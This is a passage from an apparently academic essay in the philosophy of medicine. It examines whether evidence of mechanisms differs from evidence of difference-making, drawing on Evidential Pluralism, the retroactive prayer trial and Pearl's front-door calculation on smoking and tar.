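For Psillos and Ioannidis, this was a search for a mechanism, and it ended with an experiment much like Lind's. Their claim holds for the link between vitamin C and scurvy. But the link between citrus fruit and vitamin C rested partly on chemistry, because Szent-Györgyi showed that the fruit contained the vitamin by extracting it. One could also object that finding vitamin C, the fruit's active ingredient, specifies the cause more narrowly but leaves open how it prevents scurvy. The fuller answer is that two enzymes need vitamin C to make sound collagen, a protein in skin, gums and bone. Psillos and Ioannidis describe this pathway too, but they don't say how biochemists discovered it, so their history supports their claim for only part of the mechanism.

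The philosopher Raffaella Campaner, whom Marchionni and Reijula cite as a critic of the Russo-Williamson thesis, distinguishes mechanisms that researchers already know from those they have yet to discover. A known mechanism can support a new causal claim without further experiments, for example by analogy. To discover a mechanism, researchers have to start from correlations and usually have to intervene as well.

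One of her examples is liver cancer and aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on food crops. The regions with the highest exposure also had the highest rates of liver cancer, but hepatitis B, another cause of the disease, was common in the same places. Researchers then found that over half the liver tumours from heavily exposed regions had the same mutation in a gene that normally suppresses tumours, and that the mutation was more frequent where exposure was higher. This finding is about a single position in a gene, but it is still a correlation. Researchers turned to laboratory experiments on DNA to learn whether aflatoxins cause the mutation.

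Dragulinescu (2016), in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making*, accepts that mechanisms involve difference-making but still defends the Russo-Williamson thesis. He holds that difference-making is a necessary part of any mechanism in medicine but not the whole of it, because a mechanism also has an arrangement in space and time, starting conditions and often feedback. Trials detect from outside the "black box" the same causal relations that laboratory studies detect from inside it. Neither is reliable enough by itself, because randomisation in trials is imperfect and laboratory studies are subject to masking.

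This is a good argument for using both, and it doesn't require two kinds of evidence. Dragulinescu is less convincing on exceptions. Howick pointed out that doctors accepted radiotherapy for large obstructive goitres based on mechanistic reasoning, without a comparative trial. Dragulinescu replies that in such rare cases the evidence of the mechanism already includes evidence of difference-making, so the thesis holds. But if the same evidence can count as both, the thesis no longer requires anything beyond good evidence.

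### Activities

Many philosophers deny that difference-making relations capture what a mechanism is. Stuart Glennan, whose view Psillos and Ioannidis discuss at length, holds that activities, such as a pump's pushing or an enzyme's cutting, are something beyond the properties of things and the relations between them. He thinks that describing a heart in terms of relations leaves out what it does. If he is right, someone could know every difference-making relation in a mechanism and still lack evidence of its activities.

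Psillos and Ioannidis reply that each activity consists of changes in properties and relations. When salt dissolves in water, the dissolving consists of the changes in the salt and is not a further thing that causes them. Biologists also use the word "mechanism" for cases where nothing acts. Some molecules drift through a cell's membrane, while the cell uses energy to pump others across, and biologists describe both as mechanisms of transport.

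Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson favour activities for a different reason. They argue that a mechanism is local, so what makes it work should be found where the mechanism is, not in laws of nature or in what would happen in other possible circumstances. Psillos and Ioannidis answer that the parts of a mechanism can be local even if the principles governing them are not. For example, biochemists explain how cells use energy by appealing to the laws of thermodynamics, which hold everywhere.

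These disputes are about metaphysics, and both sides could be looking at the same laboratory results. Another of Psillos and Ioannidis's examples bears directly on evidence. A ball smashes a window while a canary sings nearby. The sound waves reach the glass at the same moment as the ball, so a complete record of everything that acted on the window would include the singing. One has to consider what would have happened without each to conclude that the ball broke the window and the canary did not. So even if activities are real and distinct, researchers who observe one still need to know whether it made a difference.

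### Production and dependence

Ned Hall argued in 2004 that people have two concepts of causation, which refer to different relations. One is dependence, which holds when the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, which holds when the cause brings about the effect through a continuous series of events in space and time. The two usually occur together, but Hall gives examples in which one holds without the other. If mechanisms work by production, such cases cast doubt on premise 2.

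When a plant dies because nobody watered it, there is dependence without production, since no process leads from the missing water to the plant's death. Scurvy is similar, because its cause is a lack of vitamin C. Psillos and Ioannidis point out that if every mechanism had to work by production from start to finish, scurvy would have no mechanism, which is plainly wrong. Dragulinescu replies that scurvy involves plenty of production, such as the formation of faulty collagen and the bleeding of the gums. Both points are fair. The later steps are ordinary physical processes, but the faulty collagen depends on the missing vitamin without being produced by it.

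Pre-emption is the reverse case, where there is production without dependence. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. Billy is ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't, so the bottle would have broken anyway. Suzy's throw produced the breakage, but the breakage did not depend on it.

David Lewis's solution was to consider each step in the causal chain separately. Suzy's rock would not be in the air if she hadn't thrown it. Once she has thrown, Billy no longer will, so if her rock vanished in mid-flight, the bottle would survive. Each step makes a difference to the next, even though Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. Premise 2 is about the individual steps, so this example does not refute it.

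Defining causation by dependence is harder to defend if Billy also throws a rock and it arrives a split second after Suzy's. Then the bottle would break even if her rock vanished in mid-flight. Lewis answered by comparing this scene with one in which Billy is absent, where Suzy's rock travels in exactly the same way and the breakage does depend on it. If only the process itself and the laws of nature determine whether a process is causal, Suzy must be the cause in both scenes. Dragulinescu accepts this answer but recognises that it borrows an idea from production accounts of causation, and so may not satisfy someone who wants to define causation by dependence alone.

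Pre-emption of this second sort doesn't much affect research into general causal claims. An experimenter can keep Billy away and see whether Suzy's rocks break bottles. Pre-emption does matter when someone wants to know the cause of a particular event. Suppose a man swallows a poison that would kill him by evening, and someone shoots him at noon. A pathologist who finds a bullet in the heart and the poison still in the stomach can tell what killed him, although the shooting made no difference to whether he died that day. The pathologist needs to know that people die when a bullet destroys the heart, and that this poison does no harm until the body absorbs it. Both are difference-making relations, but the pathologist settles the case by finding where the bullet and the poison were.

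One might reject the whole contrast by appeal to Michael Strevens, on whom Dragulinescu draws. Strevens thinks there is one basic causal relation, physical influence among the fundamental constituents of the world. On his view, facts about difference-making summarise these influences, much as an object's centre of mass summarises how its mass is distributed. Premise 2 would then be false of the most basic links. But medical researchers study enzymes, cells and patients, and the causal facts they learn at that level are facts about difference-making.

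A different example causes more trouble for the reduction argument. Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, discusses a walker who sees an enemy push a boulder down a hill, ducks, and survives. Let P be 1 if the enemy pushes the boulder and 0 if not, let D be 1 if the walker ducks, and let S be 1 if the walker survives. In a simplified form, the equations are:

D = P

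S = 1 − P + PD

Under the second equation, the walker survives unless there is a boulder and the walker doesn't duck. Pushing the boulder makes a difference to whether the walker ducks. When the boulder is on its way (P = 1), the second equation reduces to S = D, so ducking makes a difference to survival. But substituting the first equation into the second gives S = 1 − P + P², which is 1 whether P is 0 or 1. Pushing the boulder therefore makes no difference to survival, because the ducking it prompts cancels out the danger it creates.

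So even if all evidence of a mechanism is evidence of difference-making, it may only be evidence that each link makes a difference to the next. That alone does not establish that the first cause makes a difference to the last effect, because the effect may be masked, as in the hormone case. The two kinds of evidence can therefore support different conclusions even if the claim about content is true. Yafeng Shan and Jon Williamson also maintain, against the critics, that the distinction holds even if evidence of mechanisms reduces to evidence of difference-making.

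### Organisation

Cartwright mainly targets premise 1, or at least the assumption that a mechanism consists only of causal links. Peter Menzies had proposed representing a mechanism's causal structure as a set of equations, each describing how one variable depends on another and continuing to hold when someone intervenes. Cartwright tests this on a pencil sharpener designed by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. Flying a kite opens a door, which lets moths out of a cage. The moths eat a flannel shirt, and as the shirt gets lighter, a shoe comes down on a switch. Several steps later, another cage lifts, and the woodpecker under it pecks the pencil sharp.

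If K is 1 when the kite flies, D is 1 when the door opens and M is 1 when the moths escape, then D = K, M = D, and so on down to S, which is 1 when the pencil is sharpened, so S = K. Each equation describes a real difference-making relation, so if someone holds the door shut, the pencil stays blunt.

The equations leave out how the machine is put together. The kite's string runs under one pulley and over a higher one before it reaches the door, and the shoe hangs just above the switch. Any number of different machines could satisfy the same equations. If the kite flies but the door stays shut, the equations are no help in finding the fault. In Cartwright's story the top pulley had split in half, and she knew to check it because she knew how the parts worked together.

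A defender of the reduction can add the missing information as a further variable. Let R be 1 when all the parts are in place and working, and 0 otherwise. The first equation becomes D = RK, and the pulley's condition is now another difference-maker. Cartwright grants that this can be done, and even that there is "no fact of the matter" about which way of representing the machine is right. She objects that R conceals all the interesting information. Measuring R requires already knowing the design, whereas it is easy to see whether a kite is flying. There is also usually no such thing as the probability that someone will build a machine of that design, so statistical methods that suit K may not suit R.

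Woodward (2011) argues in *Mechanisms revisited* that thinking of difference-making information as organised in space and time captures some of the appeal of more geometrical accounts.

That seems about right, but it means that the claim about content is not quite true. Someone who sees that the string inside the machine passes over a pulley has evidence about an arrangement. This becomes evidence about difference-making only when combined with knowledge of what would happen if the string ran elsewhere. Similarly, Koch's explanation depended as much on the position of Altona's sand filters, between the Elbe and the people who drank its water, as on his bacterial counts. A filter's position helps determine which causal links there are, but it is not itself a causal link.

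### Evidence without an intervention

Premise 3 is initially plausible because "interventions and correlations" covers so much, but physiologists also learn from images, autopsies, molecular structures, established theory and simulations. Can any of these support a causal link without relying on earlier interventions?

Autopsies fit the premise fairly well. In 1965 Bradford Hill mentioned two findings that cohered with the view that smoking causes lung cancer, and Psillos and Ioannidis classify them as evidence of a mediator. Pathologists had found changes in the lining of smokers' airways, and chemists had isolated substances from cigarette smoke that caused cancer on the skin of laboratory animals. The animal experiments were interventions, and the airway changes are evidence about smoking only if they are more common in smokers than in other people, which is a correlation.

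Imaging is less straightforward. Suppose a brain scan shows a clot in an artery next to dead tissue in the region the artery supplies. A doctor concludes that the clot killed the tissue because doctors have already seen that brain tissue dies when its blood supply stops. The scan is new evidence about this patient, but it supports a causal conclusion only together with older evidence about difference-making.

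A moving image may do better, because the video of a macrophage engulfing a yeast cell shows the event itself, and engulfing is already a causal notion. Cartwright, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, thinks that words like "scrape", "push" and "burn" name different kinds of causing, which need not share any feature that makes them causal. If she is right, someone who has watched the engulfing seems not to need an intervention or a correlation to know that the macrophage took in the yeast.

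This looks like a real but narrow exception to premise 3. The canary was also doing something anyone could observe. The video doesn't show what drew the macrophage to the yeast, or whether engulfing it protects anyone from infection.

The structure of a molecule can also suggest a causal link before anyone has tested for it. Statins, an example Marchionni and Reijula use, lower cholesterol by competing for a site on an enzyme. Part of the statin molecule resembles the substance the enzyme normally works on, so it fits the same site and keeps that substance out. A chemist who knew both shapes would have some reason to expect the drug to slow cholesterol production. That reason depends on a general theory of how enzymes work, which biochemists developed by changing the concentrations of substances and measuring reaction rates.

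Established theory can support causal claims even where intervention is impossible. Nobody can move the Moon to test its effect on the tides, but people accept that its gravity causes them because the theory of gravity accounts for their timing and size and has succeeded in many other cases, including laboratory experiments with heavy weights. Campaner's distinction between known and newly discovered mechanisms is useful here, because researchers can use theory to apply what was learned elsewhere only after someone has learned it.

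Simulations depend the most on other evidence. A physiologist who changes a value in a computer model of the heart is intervening on the model, and the result applies to hearts only if the model's equations do. Those equations and the values in them come from earlier measurements or from assumptions. A simulation can add to this evidence by calculating how known links combine. Suppose a drug prevents three deaths per thousand patients by one route and causes two by another. If the routes don't interact, subtraction shows that the drug saves one life per thousand. If they affect each other, it may take a simulation to find out whether the drug saves lives overall. The result is valuable evidence about the mechanism as a whole, although it involves no new observation of any link.

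With the possible exception of direct observation, then, all these sources depend somewhere on interventions or correlations, but that doesn't make them interventional or statistical evidence themselves. A doctor who reads a thermometer relies on the people who calibrated it, but taking a temperature is not calibrating a thermometer. Similarly, a picture of a molecule is not an experiment on enzymes, even though we could learn little from it without such experiments. So the claim about method is right about what evidence of mechanisms ultimately rests on, but it doesn't hold for many individual pieces of that evidence. This is no objection to Marchionni and Reijula, who never made the claim.

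### Where justification stops

The first premise also causes a problem for defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis, which holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of a mechanism. If a mechanism consists of causal links, then a link such as "this chemical damages DNA" is a causal claim too. If that claim needs a mechanism of its own, so do the links in that mechanism, and so on. With one mediator for each link, the number of links doubles each round, so a single link becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, each of which needs another mechanism.

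Andersen's *A field guide to mechanisms* describes a view on which every causal interaction contains a smaller mechanism, so that there are mechanisms "all the way down". The world might really be like this, because all the levels can exist together. But if researchers had to establish each level before the one above it, they could never start.

Dragulinescu reports Psillos's observation that Glennan once held that there are no mechanisms at the level of fundamental physics. This would end the regress, but not in a useful way, since cancer researchers do not trace their claims down to particles. It would also mean that the most basic causal claims need no mechanism.

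Andersen describes a more practical view, due to Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, on which explanations "bottom out" without reaching any ultimate level. An explanation can stop early because the person giving it may take for granted what the audience already accepts. Justification requires more than this acceptance. If molecular biologists take it for granted that a certain chemical binds to DNA, somebody must have had good reason to believe it.

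A defender of the thesis could say that the different levels support each other, so no level has to come first. EBM+ compares the combination of trials and mechanisms to reinforced concrete, in which steel withstands tension and concrete withstands compression. The comparison is apt, but steel and concrete each have some strength on their own. A trial and a proposed mechanism can't make each other credible if neither has independent support.

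The simplest solution is to allow that some links need no evidence of a further mechanism. The word "normally" allows for such exceptions, and links tested in the laboratory should often be among them. Unlike a researcher studying smokers, a biologist who exposes cells to a chemical can use nearly identical cells, control what else they come into contact with, see the result within days and repeat the experiment many times. This leaves few of the doubts about confounding that evidence of a mechanism helps to remove.

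If this answer is right, we need evidence of mechanisms because the studies that doctors can carry out on patients are limited, not because the idea of a cause requires it. The critics can welcome that, and it also gives difference-making an advantage over production. Psillos and Ioannidis argue that explaining how an activity produces its effect by citing the productive activities of its parts only moves the question down a level. We can find out whether one thing makes a difference to another without going down a level. Lind, for example, learned that oranges and lemons cured scurvy about 185 years before anyone identified vitamin C.

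## Whether the distinction depends on the causal question asked

Szent-Györgyi and Svirbely's experiment on guinea pigs was much like Lind's on sailors, yet only the later one is called evidence of a mechanism. One possible explanation is that the label depends on the causal question. If the question is whether citrus fruit cures scurvy, the guinea pig experiment is about the mechanism, because vitamin C is a step between the fruit and the cure, but if the question is whether vitamin C prevents scurvy, the experiment tests cause and effect directly.

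Yafeng Shan and Jon Williamson have built this answer into Evidential Pluralism, a theory that grew out of the Russo-Williamson thesis. In *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences* (2021), they argue that the theory works even if mechanisms are only chains of difference-making relations, as they take Marchionni and Reijula to suggest.

### Two claims and two sorts of study

Evidential Pluralism combines two theses, object pluralism and study pluralism. According to object pluralism, establishing that A causes B normally requires establishing both that A and B are correlated and that a mechanism complex links them. This is the Russo-Williamson thesis, on Illari's object reading, extended beyond medicine. According to study pluralism, anyone assessing whether A causes B should normally look at both association studies and mechanistic studies, where these exist. An association study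 measures A and B together to test whether they are correlated. A mechanistic study investigates features of the mechanism linking A and B, such as a variable on the path between them or how the parts fit together.

Shan and Williamson, in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, call A and B "correlated" when they remain dependent given all *potential* confounders, the variables that might plausibly be confounders in the light of current evidence. They don't ask researchers to allow for every *possible* confounder, because then hardly anything except the largest randomised trials could establish a cause. A correlation may therefore disappear as knowledge improves. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, describes how the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged in 1987 that acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, probably causes cancer in humans. By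 1999, further studies had suggested that smoking explained the earlier correlations.

This makes the correlation claim weaker than the claim that A makes a difference to B, and it lets Shan and Williamson answer the reduction argument. An unsuspected common cause can make A and B correlated when no chain of difference-making leads from one to the other. In the case of the walker and the boulder, there is a chain but no correlation. So neither a correlation nor a chain implies the other, whatever mechanisms are made of.

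The reply works only because it shifts the contrast to one between correlation and mechanism, whereas the critics were arguing about difference-making and mechanism. Marchionni and Reijula themselves distinguish statistical evidence from evidence of difference-making, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to in their papers.

Another problem is how much the mechanism claim includes. Julian Reiss, a philosopher of social science, imagines a case in which watching violence makes some people more violent and deters others, the two effects exactly cancel, and socio-economic status entirely explains the correlation between watching violence and behaving violently. There is then a correlation and a mechanism, but no overall effect. Shan and Williamson reply that researchers should have allowed for socio-economic status, an obvious confounder, and checked for a deterrent effect. That is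 reasonable, but once researchers have shown that all the mechanisms together, including any that counteract each other, account for the correlation, it is hard to see what further evidence they would need that A causes B. The mechanism claim is then almost the causal claim itself. The correlation claim is still useful, because finding a correlation is usually much easier than tracing every mechanism.

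### One study, two roles

A study is an association study or a mechanistic study only relative to a particular A and B, because both definitions mention them. Shan and Williamson's example is a social programme, A, meant to change some behaviour, B, that is hard to measure. Researchers measure people's intentions, D, instead. If they test whether the programme and the intentions are correlated, their study is an association study for A and D. The same study is a mechanistic study for A and B, because intentions are supposed to be a step on the way to behaviour. It isn't also an association study for A and B, because nobody measured B.

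Suppose that 60% of people who receive a leaflet about giving blood say they intend to donate, compared with 40% of people who don't receive it. If people got the leaflet at random and the groups were large, the difference is good evidence that the leaflet affects intentions. But it doesn't show how many of the people the leaflet persuaded will give blood.

Shan and Williamson therefore speak of two "possible roles" that a study can play for a particular causal claim. A study can play both at once, as the experiment on savings defaults did. Parkkinen and colleagues call this a mixed study.

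These roles are easy to overlook when a trial is well designed. A reviewer who graded trials by their design would give top marks to a large randomised trial of a drug against irregular heartbeat, and might then apply the same grade to the claim that the drug saves lives, even though the trial covers only one supposed step towards that outcome.

### How studies support claims

Shan and Williamson set out their theory in a diagram. At the top is the claim that A causes B. Below it are the claims that A and B are correlated and that a mechanism links them. At the bottom are the association studies and the mechanistic studies, and just above the latter are specific hypotheses about the mechanism, such as "vitamin C is what cures scurvy". Arrows show five ways in which evidence can support a claim:

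- Association studies can support the claim that A and B are correlated.
- Association studies can also support the claim that some mechanism links them.
- Mechanistic studies can support specific hypotheses about the mechanism.
- Those hypotheses can support the claim that some mechanism links A and B.
- The same hypotheses can also support the claim that A and B are correlated.

In the diagram, arrows cross between the two columns because a study of one sort can also support the claim associated with the other. These arrows distinguish this theory from one that requires two types of evidence.

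Even when several good association studies agree on a large correlation, Williamson allows researchers to infer a mechanism only if they have ruled out other explanations, such as rising trends, and there is no other evidence against a mechanism. He offers only one possible example from the cancer agency's evaluations, the finding that mists from strong inorganic acids cause cancer.

The trial of retroactive prayer fails the last of these conditions. Leibovici (2001), in *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes in patients*, used the records of 3,393 adults who had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000 he randomly divided them into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one. In that group 28.1% had died in hospital, compared with 30.2% in the other. A difference at least that large would turn up about 40% of the time if prayer did nothing (P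 = 0.4). But the prayed-for group had also had shorter hospital stays (P = 0.01) and shorter fevers (P = 0.04).

Similar figures for a new antibiotic would have been encouraging. Williamson argues that we should reject the figures for prayer because no mechanism compatible with current science could allow a prayer to shorten an illness that ended years earlier. He thinks we therefore can't infer either a mechanism or a genuine correlation, meaning one that would hold beyond the patients in the sample.

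Leibovici later gave a different reason, which *Divine intervention?* quotes. He wrote that if the probability that a treatment works is "infinitesimally low" before a trial, the results will not really change it. For example, if the results were twenty times as likely if the prayers worked as if they didn't, odds of one in a billion that they worked would rise to about one in fifty million. Williamson objects that the starting odds are subjective. But they are so low because of what we know about time and causation. Williamson rules out a mechanism for the same reason, so the two explanations rely on the same evidence.

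Reviewers who look only at association studies can miss that evidence. *Divine intervention?* criticises a review of prayer trials from Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical research. The reviewers included Leibovici's trial without mentioning that the prayers came years after the outcomes. The trial carried 75% of the weight in their combined result for deaths, which was statistically significant.

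The prayer trial also shows a gap in the diagram. Nobody has done a mechanistic study of retroactive prayer. The evidence against a mechanism is general scientific theory, and the bottom of the diagram includes only studies. Clarke and colleagues had listed established theory as a source of evidence of mechanisms, so Shan and Williamson could easily add it. But then association studies and mechanistic studies would no longer cover all the evidence.

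The cancer agency found that a large international study and a Swedish study linked the heaviest mobile phone use to certain cancers. The evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation, and it neither accepted nor ruled out that phones cause cancer. Leaving the question open makes sense because researchers had only failed to find good evidence of a mechanism, whereas for the prayers there was strong evidence that none exists.

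Parachutes illustrate how we can infer a correlation from hypotheses about a mechanism. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They were making fun of people who accept no other evidence. A falling person stops speeding up when air resistance equals their weight, and air resistance increases in proportion to area and to the square of speed. A canopy that multiplies the area by a hundred therefore cuts the final speed to about a tenth, say from 200 kilometres an hour to 20. Anyone who knows this, and knows what happens to people who hit the ground at each speed, doesn't need to compare groups of jumpers to expect parachutes to prevent injuries.

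The example is less helpful than it seems because people have also seen or heard of many falls with and without parachutes, with enormously different outcomes. Williamson himself relies on these unsystematic observations as well as the mechanism. A supporter of evidence-based medicine could say that such a large effect needs no support from a mechanism.

The same doubt arises about a treatment for newborn babies whose immature lungs cannot supply enough oxygen. A machine adds oxygen to their blood outside the body. Observational studies suggested that this raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood in detail how it worked. They still carried out at least five or six randomised trials, in which babies in the control groups died. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were unnecessary. They may be right, but the case can't show how far that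 is because doctors understood the mechanism and how far it is because the effect was so large.

### Exposure-outcome evidence

Fiorentino and Dammann, writing as epidemiologists, think the phrase "difference-making evidence" has caused some of the confusion. "A makes a difference to B" sounds like another way of saying that A causes B. If it is, evidence of difference-making is evidence of causation, and it makes no sense to say that a causal claim also needs evidence of a mechanism. They propose "exposure-outcome evidence" for evidence from trials or observational studies that a putative cause and effect occur together more often than expected by chance.

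The new name is an improvement, since epidemiologists measure exposures and outcomes and infer the rest. But Fiorentino and Dammann's definition also requires that causation be a biologically possible and scientifically plausible explanation of the association. Leibovici's trial therefore provides no exposure-outcome evidence, because a prayer in 2000 could not have cured a fever in 1995. Classifying a study as exposure-outcome evidence would then require a prior judgement about mechanisms. It would be simpler to drop the condition and say that the trial found an association that nobody should interpret causally.

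They divide mechanistic evidence into three sorts. Entity-based evidence shows which parts exist and how they are arranged. Activity-based evidence, such as the video of a macrophage engulfing a yeast cell, shows directly what the parts do. Association-based evidence, by far the most common in their field, consists of correlations between steps from exposure to outcome.

Fiorentino and Dammann argue that association-based evidence differs from exposure-outcome evidence only in that it concerns one step within a broader causal claim. They say that how a finding is classified depends "purely" on the claim someone is interested in. For example, an association between a diet high in LDL cholesterol and fatty deposits in the arteries is exposure-outcome evidence that the diet causes arterial disease, but mechanistic evidence that the diet causes early death. Fiorentino and Dammann made this point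 six years before Shan and Williamson made it about A, D and B.

### Is causal inference just statistical inference?

In his 2025 essay, Williamson argues against the strong view that finding causes is a purely statistical problem. One might infer this view from the claim that every association found in the laboratory answers a causal question of its own, whether large or small. Williamson contrasts it with the weak view, held by Bradford Hill, that statistical techniques are useful for finding causes. Williamson thinks the strong view has gained ground since the 1990s through evidence-based medicine and the work of Judea Pearl. Pearl is not an ideal example, because many of his methods start from causal assumptions that the data alone do not supply.

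Williamson partly blames the strong view for the replication crisis, in which researchers in several sciences repeated published studies and often failed to get the same results. He thinks an association that fails to reappear does damage only when researchers have already treated it as proof of a cause, because they must then withdraw an established causal claim as well. They would have had fewer such claims to withdraw if they had waited for evidence of a mechanism.

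That is plausible, but the essay doesn't compare how well findings have held up with and without evidence of a mechanism. Findings with such evidence might not have done better, since many mechanistic studies are themselves small statistical studies that could fail to replicate.

His argument against the strong view is that qualitative studies can also provide evidence of mechanisms. The leaflet about giving blood suggests another argument, which applies even when all the studies are statistical. Suppose a separate survey finds that half of all people who intend to give blood go on to do so. The leaflet created 20 extra intending donors per hundred people, so if half of them give blood, there will be 10 extra donations. But people who needed a leaflet to persuade them may be less committed, and if only one in ten of them gives blood, there will be 2. Neither survey shows which figure is right.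 A researcher has to either combine the two results by assuming something about how the leaflet works or measure donations directly, which would be an association study for the original question.

### Changing the question

If a study's role depends on the question, rewording the question may change the role. François Claveau, a philosopher of economics, discussed the claim that stricter rules for receiving unemployment benefit reduce the unemployment rate. He argued that economists had accepted it on mechanistic evidence alone, because nobody had a measure of strictness that was comparable across countries. Shan and Williamson replied that there was evidence of a correlation in individual countries. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, researchers had found that people moved from benefits into work faster if the authorities imposed a sanction or warned them of one.

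These studies measured how quickly claimants found work, but the claim was about the unemployment rate. If a claimant under threat of a sanction takes a job that another unemployed person would otherwise have got, the claimant leaves unemployment sooner but the rate stays the same. So by Shan and Williamson's own definitions, these look like association studies for the effect of sanctions on finding work, and mechanistic studies for their effect on the unemployment rate. Shan and Williamson cite the same Dutch and Swiss studies twice, first as evidence of a correlation and then as evidence of a mechanism. The diagram allows this, because evidence about a mechanism can support a correlation. But a reader who didn't notice that the effect in question had changed might think that two separate bodies of evidence supported the claim.

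How the cause is described can matter just as much. In 2002 the cancer agency had evidence from patients that certain Chinese herbs cause cancer. It judged that the same evidence gave only "limited" support to the claim that aristolochic acid, a substance in those herbs, was responsible. Some years later it had little new evidence from patients but far more about the mechanism, and it concluded that the acid does cause cancer.

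Redescribing a study doesn't always make it mechanistic. Claveau thought the first step towards mechanistic evidence was to describe the cause and effect at a lower level, for example by looking at the strictness of rules and unemployment in the United States alone. Shan and Williamson answer that a result for one country doesn't reveal anything about how strict rules reduce unemployment. A mechanistic study has to concern something that helps connect the cause to the effect, and a smaller instance of the same cause and effect doesn't help connect them.

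If the question is still whether A causes B, a study of A and D remains mechanistic when researchers discover a further variable between A and D. If D turns out not to be on the path from A to B, whether the study counts as mechanistic depends on the definition. Parkkinen and colleagues define mechanistic studies as ones about a variable that *is* on the path, while Shan and Williamson require only that someone has hypothesised that it is. If a steadier heartbeat does nothing to keep patients alive, then on the stricter definition the trials showing that drugs steadied the heartbeat were never mechanistic studies of survival, although nobody knew that at the time. Shan and Williamson's definition is more practical, because reviewers have to classify studies before they know how the mechanism works.

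If the distinction depends on the causal question asked, a trial showing that a drug causes hair loss becomes relevant to whether the drug causes depression as soon as someone suggests that losing hair makes patients depressed, even though the data have not changed. This is odd, but it is true of evidence generally. A fingerprint in a police file, for example, may mean nothing until detectives have a suspect.

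A distinction that depends on the question can still be objective. The same person may be a witness for the defence in one trial and for the prosecution in another, and in each trial there is a fact about which side called them. Likewise, once A and B are fixed, there is a fact about whether a study measured both. But nobody can sort studies into association studies and mechanistic studies once and for all. If two kinds of evidence must differ in a way that doesn't depend on the question, a study of A and D belongs to neither kind.

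The classification of some evidence depends less on the causal question. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out how the molecule might copy itself, though they cautioned in 1953 that their mechanism was speculative. The images were evidence about how a molecule's parts are arranged. They did not show whether two variables were correlated across many cases, so no causal question would make them an association study. But they are evidence of a mechanism only for some questions, such as how a parent's mutation reaches a child. Fiorentino and Dammann think that in the health sciences such evidence can rarely establish a mechanism without associations to support it.

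## What evidence about intermediate steps adds

Even if the critics are right that evidence about the steps of a mechanism is the same kind of thing as evidence about the overall cause and effect, it could still help in cases where the other can't. If a gene makes people both smoke and get cancer, surveying another million people won't help separate the effect of smoking from that of the gene, because the gene will distort the new figures too. Measuring something that lies between smoking and cancer might help.

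### Tar in the lungs

Judea Pearl showed how this could work, using invented figures. In his example, half the people smoke. Tar has built up in the lungs of 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers, and the cancer rates are as follows:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 85% | 90% |
| Non-smokers | 5% | 10% |

The cancer rate among all smokers is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 90% = 85.25%. Among all non-smokers it is 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.75%. These rates make smoking look deadly, but in each row of the table, people with tar have a slightly lower cancer rate than people without it.

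Pearl supposes that an unmeasured gene may affect both smoking and cancer. He then makes three assumptions about tar:

1. Smoking affects cancer only by way of tar.
2. Nothing unmeasured affects both smoking and tar. The gene, for instance, leads to tar only by leading people to smoke.
3. Among people with the same smoking habits, those with tar and those without don't differ in anything else that affects cancer.

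With these assumptions, we can work out the effect of smoking one link at a time. The second assumption implies that the difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers is entirely due to smoking. So 95% of people would have tar if everyone smoked, and 5% would if nobody smoked.

The effect of tar on cancer is harder to estimate. Most people with tar are smokers, who may also have the gene, so comparing everyone who has tar with everyone who doesn't would be misleading. But the third assumption makes the comparison fair within each row of the table. Half the population is in each row, so if everyone had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%. If nobody had tar, it would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

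Under the first assumption, smoking affects cancer only through these two links. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 50% = 45.25%. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 50% = 49.75%. In this imaginary population, smoking slightly protects people from cancer.

The general version of this calculation is the front-door formula. For a cause X, a mediator M and an effect Y, it says that

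P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum gives the effect of tar on cancer, averaged over the actual mix of smokers and non-smokers (x′). The outer sum combines this with the effect of smoking on tar.

The gene could explain why the raw rates are so misleading. Suppose that everyone with the gene smokes and nobody else does, that without tar 90% of carriers and 10% of other people get cancer, and that tar lowers each rate by 5 percentage points. This would produce exactly the rates in the table. Making everyone smoke would not give anyone the gene. The carriers' cancer rate would stay at 85.25%, the others' would fall from 9.75% to 5.25%, and the average would be 45.25%, as the formula predicts.

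All the numbers in the calculation come from observing people without intervening, so the data are purely correlational. The three assumptions are claims about what causes what, and the survey can't test them. Any set of rates for these three variables is compatible with Pearl's assumptions, because an unmeasured gene could account for whatever tar does not. The same rates are compatible with a second account, in which no such gene exists and smoking causes cancer mainly by a route that bypasses tar. In that case the raw comparison is correct, and smoking raises the cancer rate by 75.5 points. A larger survey would not help anyone choose between these two accounts.

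Knowledge of lungs and cigarettes would help in judging these assumptions. The first is false if smoke contains other harmful substances, as real smoke does. The second is false if carriers of the gene clear tar from their lungs more slowly. The third is false if some people work in polluted air that leaves tar in their lungs and also causes cancer in other ways. So critics of the distinction can point out that measuring tar only provides more correlations. Its defenders can reply that these correlations are useless to anyone who doesn't already know a lot about the mechanism.

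Both are right, but the raw comparison also depends on the causal assumption that nothing confounds the relationship between smoking and cancer. By measuring tar, researchers can replace that assumption with three others, which is an improvement only if the three are easier to defend.

### Paths that cancel

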